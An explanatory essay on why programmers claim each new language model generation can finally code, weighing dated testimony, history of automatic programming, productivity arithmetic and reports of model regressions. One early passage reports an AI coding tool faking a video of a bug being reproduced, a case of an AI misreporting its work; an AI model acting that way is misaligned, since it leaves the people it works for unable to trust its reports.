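# Claims that AI can finally program: why each model generation brings them, and what they are worth as evidence

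## What the claim says, and what is needed to judge it

In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that Claude Opus 4.5, a language model released a year earlier by the AI company Anthropic, was the first to get most of his daily coding problems right, and that he doubted he would ever go back to typing most of his code by hand. (A language model is an AI system trained on text and code that produces text or code in response to a request.) Programmers have said roughly the same about new language models since 2021, both before and after Opus 4.5.

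The remark usually claims that the new model is useful for the speaker's work, that earlier models were not, and that programming as a whole has therefore changed or soon will. Willison's post makes all three claims, since it also says that he used to correct older models so often that they didn't clearly save him time, and that software development has "transformed beyond recognition" in a year. The claims should be judged separately, because a person can be right about one and wrong about another.

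The claim that a new model is useful can be true every time someone makes it. "Useful" means that the model now saves this person time on this kind of task, and each round of models can add another kind of task. Willison counts three such jumps in twelve months. In November 2025, everyday coding became reliable. In the summer of 2026, models became able to take a goal and some tools and keep working until they reached the goal. One of them, asked about a display glitch in a browser, built its own screenshot tool and logging server to track it down. By the autumn, models could make 3D games that people wanted to keep playing. None of these jumps contradicts an earlier one. A model can also be useful without being trustworthy. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Dan Luu describes an AI tool that faked a video of a bug being reproduced. The tool then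 correctly identified the cause, and Luu still counted the episode as a huge time saver.

Suspicion starts with the statement that earlier models were not useful. In *Let's talk about LLMs*, James Bennett (2026) argues that the repetition discredits the claim, because nobody would need to announce this leap if an earlier one had been the real one. That argument works only if the same people keep making the same claim. Suppose one programmer found a model good enough for writing tests in 2023, and another found the first model good enough for tracing bugs through a large system in 2025. Their claims may sound contradictory when heard in sequence, but both can be true. A real conflict requires one person, doing the same work, to call a model good enough one year and say the next year that nothing had been good enough until now. Bennett's argument does apply to anyone who declared the whole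 profession transformed each time.

Dated records can reveal such conflicts, and they are messier than memories. At the end of 2024, Willison (2024), in *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024*, judged that AI agents had not really happened yet. A year later, Willison (2025), in *2025*, called them extraordinarily useful and mentioned using the web version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, almost daily since its launch in October. Yet according to his November 2026 post, he did not rely on Claude Code day to day until Opus 4.5 came out on 24 November 2025. Both accounts can be true if he used it for side experiments in October and for his main work later, and he had indeed been running research projects that way. Still, someone who read only the later post would place the turning point about a month after he had started using the tool almost daily.

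The user changes along with the model. In *What changed my mind about building with AI*, Roland Leth (2026) describes returning to AI coding after several failed attempts. Leth could not say whether the earlier trials had been unfair, the models had improved, or both.

As for programming as a whole, no amount of personal experience can establish that it has changed. Capella Sánchez (2026), in *Writing code by hand is over, forever*, has about as sweeping a title as one could ask for. The facts underneath are that Opus 4.5 crossed a threshold for one programmer, and that one company's team went from around 200 to 300 merged code changes a month without more bug reports. That is decent evidence about the team. Getting from there to the profession takes some arithmetic, which Bennett borrows from the software engineer Fred Brooks. If a tool removes a share *p* of all the effort in a project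 and leaves the rest alone, output per hour rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − *p*)

Brooks's scheduling rule gave coding one-sixth of the time on a software task. If coding became instantaneous, programmers would therefore get 20% more done in the same time. A tenfold gain would require eliminating nine-tenths of the total effort. Jacob O'Bryant's *2x, not 10x* (2026) calls the models "maybe even a 2x improvement", but even that would require them to take over half of a programmer's work.

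The formula does not cap what current tools can achieve, because they also run tests and hunt for bugs, which Brooks counted outside coding. It shows which number matters, and a programmer's delight at how fast the code appears is a poor guide to that number. Willison himself stops short of the full conclusion. In a *Lenny's Podcast* episode titled "Coding is solved", Willison (2026) said that typing out the code was the only one of an engineer's responsibilities that was fading away, and that engineering skill was the reason he could work so fast with the tools.

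### From completing lines to running the job

What programmers were judging changed a good deal over these years. In 2021 GitHub Copilot put a language model inside the editor, where it proposed the next few lines as the programmer typed. ChatGPT and then GPT-4, both from OpenAI, moved the exchange into a chat window in 2022 and 2023. The programmer described a piece of code, copied the answer, pasted it in, ran it, and went back with the error message. Pinecoder (2026), in *My old job feels very distant now*, describes working this way, first on tests in Ruby, a language the writer disliked, and later on a computer vision project in an unfamiliar field. Where the model began to invent things, the programmer took over and worked out the missing part. (Pinecoder came to completion in the editor only after chat, so individuals did not always follow the industry's order.)

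A coding agent is a language model that takes over the copying, running and retrying by editing files, running commands and reacting to the results over many steps. Willison first used something like this in early 2023, when OpenAI's Code Interpreter let ChatGPT run Python code, but the big year for coding agents was 2025, after Anthropic released Claude Code in February.

A model cannot open a file by itself. It needs a harness, which is software such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex that supplies it with tools, files and instructions. So anyone who judges "the model" is judging the model and the harness together, and either may have improved since they last used them. The change in November 2025 came mainly from the models, since Claude Code was already nine months old.

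A model generation is a round of new releases that users treat as a step beyond the previous round. Version numbers don't reliably mark a new generation. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic released a major upgrade of Claude 3.5 Sonnet under the same name, and developers began calling it 3.6.

| When | Models and tools | What was new for programmers |
|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | GitHub Copilot (preview) | Completion of code in the editor |
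| November 2022 | ChatGPT | Code by conversation |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | A stronger model in the same chat window |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded in October) | Better code from chat and editor tools |
| September 2024 | OpenAI o1 | "Reasoning": working through steps before answering |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Code | A coding agent on the command line |
| May to August 2025 | Claude 4, GPT-5 | Stronger models for agents |
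| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and its Codex versions | Agents that many users found reliable enough for daily work |
| April to June 2026 | Claude Mythos (restricted), Claude Fable 5 (public) | Agents that pursue a goal with little direction |
| By November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Neon, Claude Fable 5.2 | Similar persistence from several companies; better 3D and game work |

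### Why code improved so much

Basic training teaches a language model to predict text, which gives it a good sense of what code looks like, but code that looks right often fails. From o1 onwards, the AI companies put much more effort into a further stage called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. The model attempts a task, and a program checks the outcome, such as whether the tests pass or the number is correct, so nobody has to grade each attempt by hand. Training then adjusts the model to make the steps behind successful attempts more likely, and the cycle repeats over a great many tasks.

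Software suits this method unusually well because a computer can run the code and check the result. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom Willison quotes in the 2025 review, says models trained this way learned to break problems into intermediate steps and to go back and forth between approaches. By his account, companies used computing power they had meant for basic training on this stage instead, and most of the year's progress came from it. Agents also need to work in steps, for example when they search one layer of the code after another for the cause of an error message. *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* (sahilds1, 2026) relays a talk in which Willison connected the good agents of November 2025 with a year of such training at OpenAI and Anthropic.

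Progress should be greatest where a machine can check the result, and that fits O'Bryant's experience. The models do well at making a button that works and confirming that it works, but much less well at deciding whether the code could be structured to be easier to maintain. Programmers whose work leans towards questions of structure therefore have less progress to report. Steady improvement can also feel abrupt, so a programmer can perceive a leap even if the model made none. Willison (2026), in *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, calls the November 2025 models incremental improvements that happened to cross "an invisible line" between often making mistakes and being dependable enough for daily use.

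### Programming had been automated before

People were announcing the automation of programming long before language models existed. In the early 1950s "automatic programming" could mean just letting programmers write symbols in place of numeric addresses, yet Backus recalled in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (1981) that some promoters credited their systems with "almost human abilities" to understand what users needed. Most programmers were deeply sceptical. John Backus led the IBM team behind Fortran, a language that let people write formulas and left the machine instructions to a translating program. In 1954 the team expected it to virtually eliminate coding and debugging. Fortran reached customers in April 1957, and by the autumn of 1958 it was producing more than half of the instructions for the 66 or so computers of the model it served. In 1985 the computer scientist David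 Parnas remarked that automatic programming had always been "a euphemism for programming with a higher-level language" than programmers had at the time (quoted in Bennett, from Brooks). By then fourth-generation languages were in fashion. Users of these languages stated the result they wanted and left more of the procedure to the machine. James Martin's 1982 book *Application development without programmers* (preface in Willison) predicted that most computers would have to work "at least in part without programmers". INPUT's *Fourth Generation Languages Update* (1985) called such claims "all too familiar". New Jersey had built its vehicle registration system in one of these languages. Responses that should have taken five seconds took more than five minutes, and the police could not check registrations. INPUT, a consultancy, still saw some use for the languages. By the usual estimate they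 cut development to a fifth of the time, but programming and testing made up only about 15% of a system's lifetime cost, so the saving comes to about 12% of that cost.

Fortran is the more instructive case, because the claim about the tool was largely right. A machine took over most of what people in 1954 called coding, and people went on programming at a higher level. Evidently, machines can write more than half of all code without that determining what happens to the trade. INPUT asked two questions about any tool that promises to make computers easier to use, "Easy for whom?" and "Easy for doing what?" Both apply unchanged to language models.

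The history of these claims is weak evidence about how far language models will go. It consists of a few cases, which people remember partly because the promises were so inflated. The tools also work differently. A Fortran translator needs an exact procedure, while a coding agent accepts a vague request, runs the code it has written and revises it. Repetition does not refute the enthusiasts or the critics, whose objections also recur. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive quoted in Willison (2024), pointed out that critics had accused every generation of tools since Fortran of making people dumber or of not being real programming.

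### What each kind of evidence can answer

- Dated testimony tells when a particular person began to find the models useful, and for what. It is the only way to see whether anyone has contradicted an earlier statement.
- Reports of disappointment and decline tell whether the usefulness lasted once the novelty wore off. They also correct for the fact that people with a success to describe are more likely to write about it.
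- In a randomized controlled trial, chance decides who, or which task, gets the AI tool, so the trial can tell whether the tool changed how long the work took. Programmers' own estimates cannot replace this: in an experiment by the research group METR, which Bennett cites, programmers whom AI had slowed down believed it had sped them up. Trials take time, however, and the usual reply to a disappointing one is that it tested last year's models.
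- Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Some researchers also measure a model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. Both can tell whether ability jumped when opinion did, though not whether a given person's work got any faster.
- Surveys tell how many programmers use the models and what they believe about them. Records of use, such as counts of merged changes, tell what they did. Together these bear on programming as a whole, which no single testimony can.
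- Old forecasts, set against what happened, tell how well people have judged the speed of change when they said that AI would soon write most code.

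## What programmers said as each generation arrived

### Copilot and chat

After a year with GitHub Copilot, the WordPress developer Mark Jaquith (2022), in *GitHub Copilot*, wrote that it had "utterly changed" how he worked and that he could never go back. Early on, he typed a comment asking for a function that reverses the text of a blog post on Thursdays, and Copilot wrote a working one with a single unnecessary line. He had no earlier model to compare it with, so he compared it with looking things up on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. He asked fairly little of it: to finish an obvious pattern, remember the order in which a PHP function takes its inputs, and offer something to continue with when he slowed down. He praised it even though, he said, it couldn't write whole applications or make architectural decisions. He used it for free, as GitHub allowed maintainers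 of popular open-source projects to do. GitHub's *Research* (2022) reports similar enthusiasm from early users, who call Copilot an indispensable part of their day, but GitHub sells the product.

In January 2024, during the GPT-4 period, Willison (2024) quoted Salvatore Sanfilippo, the creator of the Redis database. Sanfilippo said he had used language models extensively since ChatGPT appeared, to write code faster and to avoid spending mental energy on parts of programming that did not deserve it. When he knew nothing about a subject, a model could often help him learn enough to continue alone. He was describing ChatGPT and models he ran on his own computer, not GPT-4 specifically, and he did not expect them to go beyond existing knowledge.

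Neither man dismissed an earlier model. That part of the claim needs a predecessor to dismiss, and by 2024 there were several.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet

*Switching from IDE and Vim to Cursor* (2024) shows the full pattern. Its writer first tried Cursor, a code editor built around language models, in 2023, but found it not particularly useful and blamed the underlying model. With GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, the writer found Cursor more convenient than asking questions in ChatGPT, and with Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched to it completely. The task was mostly boilerplate, the routine code that takes up much of the time in a larger project. This programmer gave up on Cursor in 2023, while Sanfilippo was regularly using chat.

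In *Replacing my Right Hand with AI*, Erik Schluntz, who worked at Anthropic, describes breaking his hand on the way to work and then writing all his code for two months by voice and with Claude, including more than 3,000 lines in one week. He conceded that much of it was boilerplate, but said he was never going back. His post is dated 30 July 2024, less than six weeks after Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out, so he must have used an older model for some of those two months.

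A team at the software company StrongDM set a much higher standard and still dated its turning point to 2024. Willison reports that the team started work in July 2025 because its members had noticed that, with the October 2024 revision of Claude 3.5, correct steps in long agent tasks had begun to build on one another, where previously errors had piled up. Other programmers would later describe the models of November 2025 in nearly the same words.

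### The agents of 2025

Claude Code appeared in February 2025. By April, Nolan Lawson was calling it far more capable than he had expected (quoted in Willison 2025). He used it to ask questions about a large codebase, write tests, and change every call to a certain function. He also said it took the joy out of the work and left him feeling like a babysitter. The same month, Gergely Orosz, who writes the newsletter *The Pragmatic Engineer*, was making large changes to old side projects he usually avoided. He called the tools a "massive multiplier" for experienced developers (Willison 2025).

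The best-known statement of that year was *My AI Skeptic Friends Are All Nuts*, published in June by Thomas Ptacek, a programmer who had shipped software for about thirty years. Ptacek argued that talented people were refusing, out of spite, to hand over work that language models already did better. He said programmers were still responsible for whatever they merged, and that reading a machine's dull, repetitive code was part of the job. "Useful" here meant that an agent did the tedious work and a competent person checked it.

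Ptacek also told readers to disregard some of their own experience. He wrote that anyone who had tried and failed to use a language model for code six months earlier, or "God forbid" two years earlier with Copilot, had not been doing what serious users now did. The cut-off had a factual basis, because Claude Code did not exist six months before June 2025. But the same rule can be repeated indefinitely, and if every bad experience is dismissed after six months, none can count against the claim. Ludicity's *Contra Ptacek's Terrible Article On AI* asked why the enthusiasts had sounded just the same six months before.

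Ptacek's view was milder than his essay's title. In the discussion that followed, as Willison noted, he said he wanted to break up a stale argument more than to persuade the sceptics. On 7 November 2025, shortly before the models that impressed so many others, Willison (2025) quoted him as liking agents but not being awed by what they could do. His employer, the cloud company Fly.io, also had a commercial interest. It ran the essay on its blog, and by the time of *Turn And Face The Strange* it was selling computers designed for agents to work on.

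### Andrej Karpathy, 2022 to 2026

Andrej Karpathy, who co-founded OpenAI and once led the AI team at Tesla, has publicly described his own coding often enough that readers can check whether he contradicts himself.

Andrej Karpathy wrote in December 2022 that Copilot already produced about 80% of his code, at about 80% accuracy, and that it was hard to imagine going back to manual coding, according to SiliconANGLE's *As generative AI accelerates coding for developers* (2023). In August 2024 he tried Cursor with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and thought it was now a "net win" over Copilot. Benzinga's *Former Tesla Autopilot Head And Ex-OpenAI Researcher* reports that over "the last few days" his programming had been mainly writing English.

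By October 2025 Karpathy had gone back to writing code by hand. He had just spent a little over a month building nanochat, about 8,000 lines of almost entirely handwritten code that cover every step of making a small version of ChatGPT. He had tried agents a few times and found them "net unhelpful", Futurism reports, perhaps because the project was too unlike the code they had learned from. He explained the problem to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Nanochat trains its model on eight graphics processors at once, which must keep combining their results. Programmers normally use a ready-made component for that, but Karpathy had written his own, and the models kept suggesting the standard one. They also added defensive checks he didn't need and used outdated functions. He found describing what he wanted in English "too much typing" compared with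 starting a line in the right place and letting autocomplete finish it.

In the same interview, Karpathy called the early agents extremely impressive and said he used them daily. They had helped him with a routine report and with rewriting one component in Rust, a language he was fairly new to. For the rewrite, he had a Python version that he fully understood and tests to catch mistakes. His harshest remark, "they just don't work", was about why people do not yet give agents the work they would give an employee or an intern. Willison (2025) noticed this distinction at the time. He agreed that agents would not replace employees that year, but said that coding agents were already here.

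Karpathy's habits then changed quickly. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* reports that he said in January 2026 that he had gone from about 80% manual coding and 20% agents in November to the reverse in December. (The manual share presumably included code completion, given what he had told Patel.) On 26 February, in a post that Willison (2026) quotes, he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", with "a number of asterisks". His example was a dashboard for analysing video, which an agent built in 30 minutes from a plain description and which he said would have taken him a weekend three months earlier (The Decoder, *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*). In March he told the *No Priors* podcast that he had probably not typed a line of code since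 December, Fortune (2026) reports.

Karpathy's February sentence is a poor summary of what he had said in October, which was that agents worked for boilerplate and for Rust but failed on nanochat. His account later changed again. According to the summary in Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, he told the investment firm Sequoia in a 2026 interview that the tools from before December had been "kind of helpful". His 80% figures for 2022 and 2025 match only by coincidence. The first was the share of code that Copilot suggested while he steered every line, and the second was the share he delegated to an agent.

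Still, Karpathy's use of agents did change between October and the spring, and that is better evidence than the adjectives he used. A dashboard is close to the kind of common code he already trusted agents with in October, but nanochat was harder for them. Willison describes a system Karpathy had built by March 2026, in which a coding agent ran hundreds of semi-autonomous experiments on how to train nanochat. Testing variations against a score is easier to automate than writing an unusual program from scratch, so this does not quite reverse his October verdict. But five months later, an agent was doing work he wanted on the same project.

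### Converts of the winter

Many of the people who spoke up after Opus 4.5 came out had been unimpressed by earlier models, which makes their accounts more interesting than those of people who had liked every model. Willison collected several of these accounts on a page about what he calls the November 2025 inflection point.

Max Woolf, a sceptic about coding agents, first had them write small programs that collected data about YouTube videos. He then started porting scikit-learn, a large and widely used Python library for machine learning, to Rust. In February 2026, with the port still in development, he wrote that Opus 4.5 and its successors were an order of magnitude better at coding than models from just months earlier, and complained that nobody could say so without sounding like a promoter. He kept setting tasks that would have taken him months, hoping the model would fail, and it kept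 doing them correctly.

Chris Ashworth, who makes software for running lights and sound in theatres, had checked the models repeatedly over two years and each time thought they were "garbage". In January 2026 he described using Claude Code to build, in a few days, a lighting-design application with an audience of three people. He thought the tool would speed up both good programmers writing good programs and bad programmers writing bad ones, and the idea of shipping code that nobody had read terrified him.

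Paul Ford, a writer who used to head a software consultancy, was less of a convert because he had found Claude Code helpful all along. In *The New York Times* in February, he wrote that it suddenly got much better in November. He called the earlier tools "halting and clumsy" and said an agent could now work for an hour and produce a whole website or application that was credible, though it might have flaws. He valued the results at what a consultant would charge, which was $25,000 for rebuilding his own site and $350,000, at 2021 rates, for cleaning up and presenting a large data set.

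People often cite Donald Knuth alongside these programmers, but his testimony is about mathematics. Knuth, one of the founders of computer science, had worked for several weeks on an open mathematical problem when he learned that Claude Opus 4.6, released three weeks earlier, had solved it. He was delighted and wrote that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI "one of these days". This is strong evidence that the model could solve a problem that had held up Knuth. It is not evidence that the model saves anyone time on ordinary software, and Knuth did not say that it does.

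Some programmers had a commercial reason to praise the models. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, reported in December 2025 that he had merged 259 sets of changes in thirty days, and that Claude Code with Opus 4.5 had written every line. A year earlier, by his account in Willison, Claude had struggled to write basic terminal commands. Jaana Dogan, a principal engineer at Google, had the opposite incentive, because Google sells competing models. She gave Claude Code a three-paragraph description of a system in her own field. It produced an imperfect toy version, but the result was good enough that she advised sceptics, in words Willison quotes, to test the agents on something they already know well.

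The easiest account to check comes from the developer of the Ladybird web browser, who used Claude Code and Codex to translate part of the browser's JavaScript engine into Rust. He decided what to port and in what order, and steered the tools with hundreds of small requests. They produced about 25,000 lines in two weeks, and he thought the work would have taken him several months by hand. The new code's output had to match the old code's byte for byte, which a computer could test, and Willison quotes him as saying he had verified that it did.

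### When did it change?

These witnesses agree that something happened in late 2025 and disagree about what and when.

| Who, and date of statement | When the models became good enough | Models named |
|---|---|---|
| Willison, 5 October 2025 | "the past few months" | Claude 4, GPT-5 |
| Willison, 4 January 2026 | November | Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 |
| Ford, quoted by Willison, 18 February 2026 | November | Claude Code, no version |
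| Karpathy, quoted by Willison, 26 February 2026 | December | None |
| Fowler, 1 May 2026 | November | Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 |
| Willison, 24 November 2026 | November | Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and its Codex versions |

OpenAI announced GPT-5.1 on 12 November 2025 and released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on the 19th. Opus 4.5 came out on the 24th. GPT-5.2 came out in December, so the posts that place it in November are wrong. Willison had the dates right five days after his January post, when LeadDev's *Why GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 are a leap forward for coding* (2026) quoted him saying the two models came out "in November and December".

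The slip matters to anyone who wants to know which model made the difference. Peter Steinberger, the programmer behind the AI assistant OpenClaw, told his readers that the step from GPT-5 and 5.1 to GPT-5.2 was "massive". If he is right, the change came in December for users of OpenAI's models, and it is wrong to credit GPT-5.1. If Willison's later version is right, GPT-5.1 had already made the difference. Nobody's memory can settle this, because four releases and the Christmas holidays fell within about six weeks.

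The holidays make the change even harder to date. Karpathy's "December" may well be the month when he had time to try the new models. Willison says that he and many others spent December tinkering and were ready to use the agents for real work in January. So people can remember a November release, a first serious trial in December or a change of habits in January as the moment when the models got good. Liz Fong-Jones of the software company Honeycomb told LeadDev that people had also worked out how to use the models more effectively, and that the tools around them had improved.

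Martin Fowler, a well-known writer on software design, made the same mistake in *November Inflection* (2026), a short piece that gives GPT-5.2 as a November release and quotes Willison's January sentence about an "invisible capability line". Fowler very probably took the date from Willison along with the idea, so the two are unlikely to be independent witnesses to what happened that month. Fowler also quotes a better kind of evidence from the programmer Adam Tornhill, who wrote his last lines of code by hand some time in late 2025 and didn't notice until afterwards that they were his last.

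Willison's own accounts conflict. In November 2026 he recalled that Claude Code had not been his "daily driver" before Opus 4.5. But on 5 October 2025, seven weeks before Opus 4.5 came out, *Embracing the parallel coding agent lifestyle* (Willison, 2025) listed Claude Code with the older Sonnet 4.5 model first among his "daily drivers". In his newsletter for that month, he wrote that he had "finally" moved on to giving agents large pieces of work on his main projects. Claude Code had written most of a redesigned permissions system for Datasette, his tool for publishing data, in over 100 commits (saved sets of changes). The accounts therefore can't be reconciled by supposing that he used it only for side experiments. The October account is more likely to be right because he wrote it at the time.

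Anthropic gave Willison a preview of Opus 4.5 for the weekend before its release, and over two days the model did most of the work on a new version of another of his tools, changing 39 files. When the preview ended on Sunday evening, with a few problems still to solve, he switched back to Sonnet 4.5 and "kept on working at the same pace" (Willison, 2025, *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*). On release day he called the new model clearly excellent but could not say with confidence that his work had revealed a meaningful difference, though six weeks later he called it an inflection point.

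Willison may have been right the second time. A model that fails less often on hard problems won't stand out in one weekend of work that its predecessor could also handle, and its advantage could take weeks to show. Opus 4.5 might also have been a modest improvement that was credited with a year of progress in models, tools and his own skill because it arrived just before people had time off. His record fits both explanations, but it rules out a sharp break that was obvious to an expert user at the time. On release day, he had no current list of tasks that existing models failed at, having let his own run out, and he concluded that it helps to keep one and try those tasks on the next model.

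### Fable and the autumn of 2026

Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, did have such a task ready when Anthropic gave him early access to Claude Fable 5. For some time he had asked new models to build an isochrone map, which shows how far a traveller can get from a city in a given time. He wrote in June 2026 that no earlier model had done even a halfway useful job. Fable worked on it for hours, using other models to do research. It gathered data on more than 2,200 specific flights, along with rail timetables and road speeds, and wrote and tested the program. The first version had only estimates for remote places such as Greenland. When Mollick complained, a second round of agents found details such as how often ships sail to Pitcairn Island.

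Mollick's larger project was a program for calibrating human judgements of messy research data against judgements by AI. Fable wrote a 19-page design and then worked for nine and a half hours. Mollick, who knows the research methods well, found errors and omissions and had the model correct them. He had spent only an hour with the result, and he expected a software engineer to find bugs that he could not. He judged the finished product by using it, whereas Jaquith had judged single lines and Ptacek had insisted on reading the code. Mollick compared himself to a patron who commissions a work and never sees it being made. He also noted that Fable cost twice as much as Opus and that the cost mounted at a startling rate.

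Fable 5 was also Willison's second inflection point, and by November 2026 he counted Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in the same class. In a later example, far removed from programming as Jaquith knew it, he gave Opus 5.5 and then Fable 5.2 access to five microphones in a room full of boxes, and they located the source of a beep to within about 40 centimetres.

His third inflection point, games and 3D modelling, shows how quickly a standard can change. In August Fable 5 built him a game about a raccoon heist that looked right but played badly. A version by GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra was better but grew dull after about 90 seconds. In September he reassured an audience that making a game fun still took a human. In October he told Opus 5.5 to make a strategy game "a LOT more fun", and after the model had tested and rebalanced it for 12 hours, he found it deeply entertaining. The comparison is not quite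 fair, because this was a different game and he may never have asked the older models for the same thing. But unlike most people who give such testimony, he had stated the limit in public before he saw a model pass it.

He could not yet say whether Fable 5.2 was a fourth inflection point or only another increment. He had used it to publish eight releases of his two main tools in three weeks, and wrote that if he could imagine a piece of software and describe it clearly, Fable could build it. He was right not to decide after only a few weeks, given how long Opus 4.5 took to look important to him.

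### How far testimony reaches

Most of these accounts are credible individually. A model did become good enough for Woolf to attempt a port he would otherwise have thought arrogant, and for Karpathy to stop typing. The best accounts describe a task that earlier models failed and the new one completed, as Mollick's does with his map. An account is weaker evidence when the writer only reports being impressed, because expectations rise as models improve. In May 2025 Steinberger was amazed when some prompts gave him code that worked straight away, and by the end of the year he expected it.

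Willison's page doesn't show how many other programmers crossed the same line. It collects posts in what he calls a "genre", in which somebody announces that coding agents got good in November. A programmer who tried Opus 4.5 over Christmas and noticed little difference had no reason to write a post, and Willison would have had no reason to collect it. He could have collected fifteen such posts, or fifteen hundred, whether the new models had won over most of the profession or a small and talkative part of it.

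The size of the benefit is even harder to measure. LeadDev quotes Willison as saying he can produce ten times as much software as before, and Ford's estimates run to hundreds of thousands of dollars. But Ashworth says he would never have written his lighting application without the model, and some of Ford's side projects had sat untouched for a decade. A program that nobody was going to write may be worth having, but the model saved no time on it, so comparing the hours it took with the hours it would have taken by hand gives no meaningful speedup. Even for the Ladybird port, whose output was checked exactly, the comparison is between two weeks of actual work and the several months its developer estimated it would have taken otherwise.

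## Disappointments, reversals and reports of decline

People lower their opinion of a model for at least three reasons: a release falls short of what they were told to expect, a service they already rely on gets worse, or months of use reveal problems that didn't show in the first week. Any of these can lead people to say "it got dumber", but only some of the complaints are about how well the model programs.

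### Releases that fell short

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promoted it for months. The company said the model was better at coding and advanced enough to make ChatGPT a PhD-level expert. Bloomberg's *OpenAI's GPT-5 Met With Mixed Reviews, Confusion in First Day* (2025) reported a mixed reception. Willison, who had early access, called it his new favourite model but also described it more modestly as "competent".

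Some of the anger at GPT-5 had nothing to do with programming. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes from someone who missed the warmth of the older GPT-4o, which had helped them through anxiety and depression. OpenAI soon promised to bring GPT-4o back. ChatGPT also had a new automatic switch that chose which model would answer, and it failed for part of the first day. As a result, "GPT-5 seemed way dumber", Altman wrote in a post reproduced by Willison (2025). Anyone who tried GPT-5 that Thursday and was unimpressed may have been reacting to this fault.

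Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) rated coding as the new model's greatest strength and blamed the disappointment on earlier promises. Two months later, Willison named GPT-5 among the models that had made agents good enough for his own work. These accounts are consistent, because a model can fall short of what people expected and still be more useful than working without it.

In the summer of 2026, people disagreed about how capable Claude Fable 5 was. The programmer Gunsch found even the best models, including Fable, very bad at decisions about security, privacy and scale. Gunsch had also tried "vibe coding" a complex app (letting a model write it with little or no review) and kept running into errors the model couldn't fix, but does not say whether that model was Fable. Luu ran a few small tests and found Fable great at some tasks and not so great at others.

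Luu had seen the same confusion over GPT-5.5. Some users said it went off track and overthought problems that GPT-5.4 handled well, while others said it was so much better that it worked out cheaper. His tests supported both camps. GPT-5.4 did better at making a piece of code run faster, and GPT-5.5 did much better at writing a program that plays a card game. Results also varied by chance. On the first task, where a score of 1.0 means no change in the code's speed, repeated runs of a single set-up had a standard deviation of 0.075, which was larger than the 0.069 gap between the average results of the best and worst OpenAI set-ups. Someone who tries a new model once, on one task, can therefore honestly report either a large improvement or a decline.

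### Services that got worse

In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude had got worse. One of them, in *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025), listed dumber edits, lost context and contradictions, and insisted that users had not imagined them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* confirms that there were real faults.

From 5 August, Anthropic's systems sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, which were set up for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August made this error far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. Because people send many requests, about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so one programmer could get a long run of bad answers while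 a colleague noticed nothing.

Two more bugs appeared in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code. The other sometimes removed the most likely word from the list of candidates from which a model picks its next word. This bug came and went depending on things such as whether an engineer had switched on debugging tools.

Anthropic's tests missed all this, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. The early reports looked like ordinary complaints, and the company investigated only when they became more frequent and persisted. Specific reports from users then helped the engineers separate the three bugs.

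Similar reports of decline appeared in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes them to three changes to the software around the models.

| Start | Change | Effect | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Lower default setting for how long the model reasons | Claude Code seemed less intelligent | 7 April |
| 26 March | Deletion of old reasoning after an hour's break; a bug repeated it on every later turn | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tools | 10 April |
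| 16 April | Instruction to keep answers short | Worse code; a 3% drop on one internal test | 20 April |

Anthropic made the March 4 change on purpose, because long reasoning had made the program appear frozen, and it told users about the change in the product. The company also says that it never intentionally degrades its models. Both statements can be true, since only the setting changed, but the tool still got worse for programmers. Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints were "grounded in real problems" and that the models were not to blame. The April instruction shipped on the same day as a new model, Opus 4.7, so it impaired the model's performance for anyone who reviewed it in Claude Code during its first four days.

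This doesn't mean that every complaint was justified. In mid-August 2025, more than 99% of Sonnet 4 requests still reached the right server, so a bad answer that week was probably an ordinary mistake. A new and specific symptom that many people report at once, such as Thai characters in an English reply, is much better evidence than a feeling that the model has become stupid. Still, many users who correctly complained in March 2026 that Claude Code had become less intelligent had only that feeling to go on.

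### What longer use revealed

In January 2026, a senior engineer in Silicon Valley told the writer Cal Newport that Claude Code had changed his job overnight, and guessed that a week's task now took him two days. Newport reports in *On AI Coding and Its Discontents* that the engineer wrote again some months later. Features he had generated with Claude Code had crashed his company's product twice, and his boss had threatened to fire him if it happened again. The code had looked reasonable, and he had found it easy to skip a proper review under pressure to work faster. He went back to writing most of his code by hand and used the models only for tests, throwaway scripts and other narrow jobs.

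His first report may have been accurate about how long the code took to produce, but it came before the crashes.

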